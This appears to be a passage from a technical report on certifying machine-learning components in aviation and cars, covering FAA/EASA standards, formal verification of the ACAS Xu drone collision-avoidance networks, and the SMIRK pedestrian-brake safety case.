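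The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build the component and covers too little about evaluating the component they deploy. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, takes a similar view in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. Pham assigns learning assurance to the developers of the training software. The model's developers are responsible for its behaviour, those who implement it for the final software, and the company seeking certification for the safety of the aircraft. Good training practice is therefore only one of several contributions to safety in Pham's account. Ford's position is close to Pham's, since Ford wants to verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

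The standard's drafters defended their approach at an FAA meeting in August 2025. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they argue that a controlled process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, that its requirements are stricter for more dangerous functions, and that it works with existing aviation standards without changing them. They also call the approach performance-based, because safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. That concedes a good deal to the FAA, because checking whether a model meets a threshold requires measuring the finished model.

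The generalisation bound shows why measuring the model is not enough either. Two developers could deliver identical networks with identical scores on the same 100,000 test images, where the first tried only one network on those images and the second tried 1,000 and kept the best. The margin is 0.39 percentage points for the first developer and 0.70 for the second. Because the networks are identical, only a record of the development can show which margin applies. A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping a private set of test images, but would then have to justify how it had collected them.

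The runway network illustrates the opposite problem. Its developers gave it as many night images as afternoon ones, so a reviewer who looked only at the data records would have seen balanced coverage. Testing revealed the network's weakness at night.

Both regulators already ask for both kinds of evidence. Collins described its training data and procedure to the FAA, and EASA wants a number for generalisation. They still disagree about which kind should count most when an applicant seeks approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that without a common process, manufacturers would have to certify each component twice, and that the cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft.

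### The state of the rules at the end of 2026

Europe's general rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. EASA (2026) lists the main documents in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

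EASA released the third edition of its concept paper, also as a proposal, on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August. The new edition extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

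The joint standard is late. Its drafters received about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, and at the time they aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It leaves out information security, which the working group is covering in a separate report. A developer could therefore follow the whole standard without showing that nobody had altered the model or its training data. The runway study's requirement on training data is similarly limited to known, non-adversarial variations.

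All this work also excludes the most critical functions. EASA will not at first accept learned components at Level A or B, the two highest levels, and developers cannot use the joint standard above Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques, and report that the standard's drafters have not agreed on any initial guidance for the top two levels. The drafters describe the standard's limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

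The restriction is reasonable given the present evidence. A learned component lacks the traceable requirements and long service record that make up for the limits of testing in conventional Level A software, and a generalisation bound falls short of the target by many orders of magnitude.

EASA does not let an applicant get around the exclusion by claiming a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system with backups. The runway design shows why, since its three networks could all fail together on a dark night.

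## Collision avoidance for drones: mathematical proof and a safety net

A generalisation bound limits how often a network is wrong, but it does not show where the errors lie. For a component with few inputs, engineers can seek a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that the network never gives a particular wrong answer within a region of inputs. A system that keeps drones away from other aircraft has become the standard test problem for such proofs.

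ACAS Xu is the drone version of a planned successor to the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. Once a second it takes in seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. It then gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

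The designers computed the advice in advance, using an optimisation that weighs the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored it in a large table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017), which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost separation. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs that score the advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, so at four bytes per number all 45 take about 2.4 megabytes, which is consistent with the reported figure of less than 3.

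This history gives the networks a specification, which most learned components lack. Anyone can compare a network's advice with the correct advice in the table. But the table has entries only at grid points, while the networks also produce advice at every point in between, and no finite number of comparisons can cover all of those points.

### Proving a property by cases

The hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute the same max(0, x) as the units in the shuttle's braking network. That network's two hidden units are enough to show how a proof works:

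`h1 = max(0, 2 * speed − gap)`
`h2 = max(0, speed − 8)`
`the brake comes on if h1 − 5 * h2 > 0`

Each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Once a solver fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions.

To prove a property, the solver searches for an input that breaks it. One requirement is that the shuttle brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the distance it covers in two seconds, for speeds up to 10 metres per second and gaps up to 9 metres. A counterexample would be a speed and gap within these ranges where the gap is less than 2 × speed and the output is zero or less. With two units, there are four cases to search.

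| h1 | h2 | Can the brake stay off when it should be on? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No. h1 is off only if the gap is at least 2 × speed, and then braking is not required |
| Off | On | No, for the same reason |
| On | Off | No. The output is 2 × speed − gap, which is above zero |
| On | On | No. The output is 40 − 3 × speed − gap, which is at least 40 − 30 − 9 = 1 |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every speed and gap in the region, including those between the points of any test grid. If the engineer raises the limit on the gap to 20 metres, the last case does contain a counterexample. At a speed of 9 metres per second and a gap of 15 metres, the output is −2 and the shuttle does not brake. The solver therefore produces either a proof or a specific input that an engineer can replay.

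Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so one ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast. In practice a solver can skip most of the cases. In the table, one contradiction ruled out both rows with h1 off, whether h2 was on or off, and in a large network a single contradiction can rule out an enormous number of cases.

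### From days to seconds

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting ReLU units into their two cases for as long as possible. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit only after five repairs. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take. A unit whose input can no longer be negative is permanently on and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden units.

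The researchers checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
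| Intruder directly ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| The expected advice throughout one particular region (four properties) | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for that. The violation in the last row was a real fault, where the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already suggested this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing.

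Current tools are far faster. The best ones pass whole ranges of values through the network and split only when the resulting range is too wide to settle the question. Suppose the shuttle's speed is between 5 and 10 metres per second and the gap is at most 4 metres. Then h1 is at least 6 and h2 is at most 2, so the output is at least 6 − 10 = −4, which is too low to prove that the shuttle brakes. The tool then splits the speeds at 8. Below 8, h2 is zero and the output is at least 6. Above 8, h1 is at least 12 and the output is at least 2. Both bounds are positive, so the shuttle brakes everywhere in the region. Graphics processors can work through thousands of such pieces at once.

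An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 main-track problems in July 2026. The ACAS Xu set has 186 problems, made from the same ten properties, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The solved problems include the five checks Reluplex had left unfinished. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually needed only a few seconds per problem.

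Network size is less of an obstacle to verification than it was. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that verification methods were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that could vary. Three years later, the verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those problems let all 150,528 pixel values in the input change slightly.

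Other sets of problems remain hard. On networks trained to be provable, the best tool solved 38 of 60 problems. On networks that read traffic signs and have weights restricted to plus or minus one, the tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 problems and proved no properties.

A verifier is also software and may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

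A wrong proof is harder to catch than a wrong counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 vision problems, a tool that finished tenth overall claimed to have proved all 200, while the next best claimed 123. The designers of that set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. The perfect score could therefore reflect either a real advance or a bug. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, requiring each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

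### What the engineers asked for

Even a flawless proof covers only the specified property. Bensalem and colleagues point out that safety specifications for learned components can be hard to derive. Developers can at least set an error rate for a detector, but for a controller they have to translate "avoid collisions" into conditions on individual outputs.

The formal version of an ACAS Xu property can cover much less than its description in words suggests. The property for an intruder "directly ahead and approaching" applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The two are closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so at the same altitude they are less than a second from impact. In that time a strong turn would move the drone sideways by about 20 feet, whereas a near mid-air collision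 means passing within 500. The aircraft also cross the whole 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds, so a system that decides once a second would usually make no decision while they are in it. The proof usefully rules out an absurd answer at that point, but the advice that prevents a collision has to come much earlier.

### Proofs about numbers that computers do not use

The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above 16,777,216 are spaced two apart. If a program adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number, the output equals the input in exact arithmetic, so we can prove that any input between 0.6 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.6. In the 32-bit format, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the output is zero for all of those inputs, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

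Solvers also make rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used such errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had declared proved.

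The competition had trouble with rounding as well. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026 the organisers have checked each counterexample against the original conditions, using one fixed version of the software that runs the network. They concede that answers very close to a boundary may still differ on another machine.

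For an aircraft, the proof has to hold on the computer on board. An engineer can allow for that computer's rounding by proving more than the requirement demands. For example, the shuttle's output was at least 2 for speeds of 5 to 10 metres per second and gaps up to 4 metres, which left a margin too large for ordinary rounding to erase. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, can instead account for rounding error in their calculations. With either method, the proof has to apply to the network after engineers have converted it for the aircraft's chip.

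### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but a collision results from many decisions, each of which changes the situation the system faces at the next. A closed-loop analysis includes this feedback.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

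Their method runs time backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small boxes of positions, headings, speeds and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, headings and speeds to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the points where the advice would have led into the box.
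4. Repeat until no earlier points remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

If none of the boxes can be traced back through earlier points to the starting distance, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one can, the researchers replay that encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs.

They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow drone, and the drone cannot get clear even though the system commands a turn immediately. A longer detection range might solve that. In another, more worrying encounter, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into the path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

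In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind, so the input jumps from one end of the scale to the other as the intruder crosses that point. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision. Engineers could have required the advice to be the same at both ends of the scale, but none of the ten properties did. Such a requirement compares two runs of one network, which the competition's input format could not express until its 2026 version.

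Simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number that developers had used to evaluate the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically as well, the average was 0.07, so if the collisions are spread evenly, about 93% of batches would contain none. In 150 million of these converging encounters, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

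Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the system with inputs rounded to points on a grid, and the original networks can give different advice between those points. A manufacturer could close that gap by flying the rounded version, though its advice would be slightly cruder. The component would then behave like a very large table again, but would fit in 3 megabytes.

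These results concern an early prototype and do not settle whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. But they show that a system can steer a drone into another aircraft even when engineers have proved many properties of its individual decisions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

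### Keeping the table as a safety net

One way to make that connection is to keep part of the old system, as Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their hybrid uses the original table wherever nobody has shown that the network agrees with it.

For the shuttle, the four cases proved that the network brakes whenever it should at speeds up to 10 metres per second and gaps up to 9 metres. It also never brakes when it shouldn't, because h1 is then zero, so it meets the requirement throughout that region. A guard can therefore use the network's output there and apply the original rule everywhere else. The check needs only two comparisons, `speed <= 10` and `gap <= 9`, which engineers can assure by conventional means.

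For ACAS Xu, the regions would be boxes in the space of distances, angles and speeds. Engineers would run a verifier on each box before release and keep the table's entries for every box where the proof failed or ran out of time. Difficult proofs would therefore use more memory rather than reduce safety. If the network agreed with the table on 90% of the entries, the remaining entries would take about 200 megabytes, far more than the networks but a tenth of the original table. The saving depends almost entirely on how often the proofs succeed.

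This design also answers much of the closed-loop problem. If the hybrid gives exactly the table's advice at every input, it flies exactly as the table would, so any evidence about the table's behaviour over whole encounters also applies to the hybrid. The hybrid would also reproduce the table's collisions. The argument weakens if "agreement" means only that the network's advice is close to the table's. Advising a weak left instead of a strong left may make little difference once, but repeating that error for thirty seconds puts the drone in a different position. To compare the two at every input, engineers must first define what the table advises between its grid points, where it has no entries.

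Few components have a complete reference answer to fall back on. A more general pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues use as the runtime layer of their proposal. A learned controller operates the system while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects any, a simpler, verified controller takes over. This fallback must be safe, but it can perform less well than the learned controller.

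The fallback has to take over in time. If the shuttle is travelling at 12 metres per second and can slow by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 18 metres to stop. A monitor that hands over with 10 metres left has detected the danger correctly, but too late for the shuttle to stop. The monitor's threshold has to be based on the physics of the fallback, including the delay in switching. A drone also needs somewhere safe to go, because it cannot simply stop in the air.

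### When the guard has to see

Both designs assume that the guard has correct data about the situation. The ACAS Xu guard receives the same distance, angles and speeds as the network, and looks up which box they fall in. If the distance is wrong, the error affects both the network and the table.

If the drone finds other aircraft with a camera and a neural network, like the traffic detector in EASA's studies, the detector may miss a small aircraft against a bright cloud. The collision-avoidance system would then receive no information about that aircraft and have no encounter to look up. To catch the error, the guard would have to detect the aircraft independently.

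A table cannot do that job, because even the tiny runway images, with 8 by 16 grey values, allow about 10³⁰⁸ different pictures. A proof cannot easily replace the table either, because nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft. The image problems in the competition mostly avoid this difficulty by starting from one picture with a known label and checking whether small changes can alter the answer. A proof of that kind applies only to that picture and slightly changed versions of it.

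Other sensors can help. Radar measures distance without recognising anything, and a transponder lets a cooperative aircraft report its own position. A guard built on such signals can be simple enough to assure, but it can miss aircraft the signals don't reveal, such as a glider that has no transponder and may return only a weak radar echo. Where no simple signal is enough, Bloomfield and Rushby envisage guards in layers. The first may use machine learning, a simpler system guards it, and the last is conventionally engineered. The last layer has to work with very little perception, perhaps by keeping the drone inside a block of airspace that other traffic avoids.

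Zheng and colleagues add that a perception component should pass its uncertainty, and the conditions in which its output is valid, to everything that depends on it. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown" so that the planner does not rely on a guess as if it were a fact. A drone could respond to "unknown" by slowing down or leaving the area. This works when an image is blurred or a monitor flags it as unlike the training data, but not when the detector misses the small aircraft against the cloud and reports an empty sky with high confidence.

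## A pedestrian emergency brake: building a complete safety case

Engineers have no lookup table or proof that covers everything a camera might see, so the safety case for a camera-based detector has to combine many weaker pieces of evidence. Manufacturers rarely publish such cases. A Swedish group of companies and researchers built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator, so that they could publish a complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and data. The industrial partners worried so much about liability that the group removed most of the record of who had contributed what and warned readers never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

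The group followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the safety case with their own claims and evidence. If they find a problem, they may have to return to an earlier stage. Even for a system as small as SMIRK, the six stages produced 34 documents, datasets and other items.

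### What the brake does

SMIRK combines a radar with a single camera and works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision on the assumption that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image and draws a box around any it finds.
3. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
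4. Simple rules reject the physically absurd, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If all the checks agree, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The safety case covers steps 2 to 4, which together make up the learned component. The group kept the operating domain very small so it could finish the case. SMIRK works on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

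### Two hazards become a detection rate

The scoping stage sets the top claim that the component meets the safety requirements the wider system places on it, within this operating domain. The partners held a hazard workshop to find those requirements and identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the group called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. One system requirement covers both dangers: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

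At the requirements stage, the claim is that more specific requirements capture this need. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the numerical limits apply to pedestrians within 80 metres. The detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians in that range, counted image by image.

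The group took the 93% figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. The figure does not fit well with another of the group's requirements, that at most 1% of five-image sequences contain more than one miss. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would have more than one miss in about 4% of sequences. To stay within 1%, it would have to find about 97% of pedestrians.

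The main evidence for the requirements is a formal inspection. Reviewers read the document separately for two weeks, then met to compare the problems they had found. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds 10 and another finds 12, with 6 in common, they have found 16 problems out of an estimated 10 × 12 / 6 = 20, so an estimated 4 remain.

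### Eight figures in a simulator

The data stage has to support the claim that the data is relevant to the operating domain, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. The group wrote scripts that made each of eight simulated people walk or run through 616 scenarios. The person crosses the road in 560 of these, which cover four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and moves along the road in the other 56. Another 100 scenarios test for ghost braking by sending a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder across the road.

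The group used different figures for training, internal testing and final verification, so the detector could not pass verification by memorising a particular figure. The developers trained it on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in a suit, and the cylinder. They ran their own tests on two other people, the sphere and the cone. The final verification used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

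The group used code reviews and plots of distances and positions as evidence of relevance and completeness. Accuracy was almost automatic because the simulator stores the position of each person it draws. For balance, the group compared the data with Swedish accident statistics and deliberately included more women than the statistics on deaths would suggest. But all the children and road workers in the simulator's catalogue were male.

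### Training and verification

At the learning stage, the claim is that the developers chose and trained a suitable model. They used YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the developers accepted boxes scoring above 0.448, where false detections on their validation images met the limit of 0.1 per 100 images. Engineers from a different company, who had taken no part in development, then verified the model.

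| Requirement | Limit | Developers' test (139,526 images) | Verification (208,884 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 99.4% (children only) |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.81% (children only) |
| False detections per 100 images, detector alone | At most 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| False detections per 100 images, with the check for unfamiliar images | At most 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
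| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Largest error in position | 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

A detection counted as false can still be of a real pedestrian, because the testers counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. A box around only a pedestrian's head and chest can fail that test, even though braking would be the right response. Most of the verification errors that remained after the extra check were of this kind and involved children far from the car.

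The 2.3% in the table is more than twice the limit, so the safety case as published marks a failed requirement as satisfied. The group's account of the developers' test compares the corresponding figure with a limit of 3%, so one of the two limits may be a mistake.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The detector alone produced too many false detections in both rounds of testing, mostly by mistaking cones, spheres and pyramids for people. SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with its check for unfamiliar images. The check uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. It compresses each image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original size. Because it was trained almost entirely on pedestrians, it rebuilds them well and other shapes badly. SMIRK calculates the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and rejects the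 image if the result is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold is a typical error of about 6% of the full range.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera picture. This worked for large changes such as fog or nightfall, but a cone took up too little of the picture to make a difference. It worked better when they gave the autoencoder only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a pedestrian's average proportions. The check then rejected every basic shape within 80 metres and cut false detections by a factor of 35 in the developers' test and 14 in verification.

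The check could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone so near, so the developers switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They set the 0.004 limit roughly where the number of rejected images equalled the number of real outliers in their validation data. At that setting, the check wrongly rejects one pedestrian for every cylinder it lets through.

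SMIRK also never reconsiders a rejected object, so if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, it will not brake for that person at all. Without this rule, it would check the pedestrian again a tenth of a second later. The people most at risk are those who look least like the three training figures, perhaps someone under a large umbrella. The check thus reduces ghost braking but increases the number of missed pedestrians, which the group justifies by relying on the driver to brake.

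### Tests in the simulated car

The claim at the deployment stage is that the component still meets its requirements once it is part of the car. The group divided speeds, distances, angles and appearances into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for basic shapes. It then chose 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 shape scenarios so that each set included every pair of values at least once. It ran each scenario once as designed and once with its numbers randomly altered by up to 10%.

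SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a basic shape. The detector typically took 22 milliseconds per image and never more than 52, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

These results show that the parts work together, but they cannot establish a low failure rate. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample, 50 successes would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in less than 6% of such encounters.

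The tests also do not penalise braking too early. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road stops from 70 km/h in about 24 metres. SMIRK starts braking 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian, so it would stop more than 50 metres short. Braking this early does no harm on the empty simulated road, but with another car close behind, it could cause the kind of accident the group feared from ghost braking.

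### The argument and its weak points

AMLAS presents safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims, the reasoning that divides them and the evidence at the bottom. A simplified part of SMIRK's case looks like this:

- **Claim:** the component meets its safety requirements in the operating domain.
  - **Sub-claim:** the detailed requirements capture the need to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
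    - *Evidence:* the formal inspection.
  - **Sub-claim:** the detector finds pedestrians well enough.
    - *Evidence:* the checks on the data and the independent verification results.
  - **Sub-claim:** the component rejects objects that are not pedestrians.
    - *Evidence:* the measured effect of the autoencoder.
  - **Sub-claim:** all of this remains true in the car.
    - *Evidence:* the system tests.

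The argument assumes that the hazard workshop found the right hazards. Under AMLAS, the evidence for this belongs in the complete vehicle's safety case. The argument also excludes deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that the group used alongside AMLAS, does not cover them. The case therefore supports safety integrity but not security integrity.

The simulated data is the most obvious part of the safety case to criticise. Verification used 208,884 images, but they show only three people on 1,848 scripted walks, with one kind of road and sky. Neighbouring images are almost identical, so a generalisation bound based on the number of images would be far too optimistic. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone scripts it, so the detector has never had to distinguish a person from a deer, a signpost or a coat on a fence. The basic shapes also all returned the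 same simplified radar echo. The group's earlier work found that similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators.

Simulated evidence is appropriate for the group's claim because SMIRK's operating domain is itself simulated. Anyone making the same claim about a real road would need to replace this evidence, not just add to it. The group expects the requirements to carry over, but the data and deployment stages to change the most.

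The 93% detection rate is harder to defend. The system tests do not show that 93% is high enough, because the detector in those tests did much better than that. They show that this particular model avoids most collisions, but a model that only just met the requirement might not. The group also did not derive the percentage from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

### Deriving the rate from the risk

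*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a derivation for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the allowed chance of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many images, so they also work out how many of those images the detector can get wrong. The example ends with a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, but the paper gives no figures for the earlier steps, so readers cannot recompute the 95%.

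Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, supplies the missing arithmetic for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six, so a failure takes seven or more misses. If each image has a chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

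P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which brings the failure probability down to about 5 in 100,000.

But consecutive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. In the extreme case, where the detector either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai says the independence assumption is only for setting the requirement, and that testers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences. This is sound if the testers measure the rate of missed signs directly, and not only the detector's miss rate per image.

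The same uncertainty affects SMIRK's 93% detection rate. If the misses were random, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten consecutive images, or one second of video, would be about 3 in a trillion. If SMIRK instead missed the same people in every image, it would fail to brake for 7% of pedestrians. The five-image requirement matters because the detection rate does not distinguish between these cases.

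Developers can relax an accuracy requirement for practical reasons even after deriving it from a safety target. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) started from a limit of one failure per 100 million hours for a system that keeps a car in its lane. Allowing for errors that persist from one image to the next, they calculated that the lane detector had to be at least 97.3% accurate. They then adopted 88.9% as a practical lower bound, which allows about four times as many errors, citing other protections in the system and the results of offline tests. Other protections can justify a lower figure, but only with a calculation of how many errors they catch, and the paper leaves the full derivation to later work. Test results cannot justify it, because measuring the model's accuracy does not establish how accurate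 it needs to be for safety.

An average can also hide the conditions in which a detector is dangerous. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a newer YOLO model on real driving images. The model detected about 65% of people both overall and on clear days, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The method starts from a weak prior belief, equivalent to one success and one failure, so the estimate for fog is 6/24, or 25%. Because there are so few observations in fog, a more optimistic prior could raise that estimate to 28%, and a more pessimistic one could lower it to 22%. The estimate for clear days, based on 4,242 observations, would hardly change.

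Herd and colleagues weight each situation by how often it occurs, which gives an overall estimate while still showing where performance is weak. A manufacturer could respond to the result for fog by collecting more data or by excluding fog from the operating domain. But the method depends on recognising the situation correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose, making the danger harder to see.

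### Looking for reasons to doubt

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that trying to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits an existing belief. A well-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for some 30 years.

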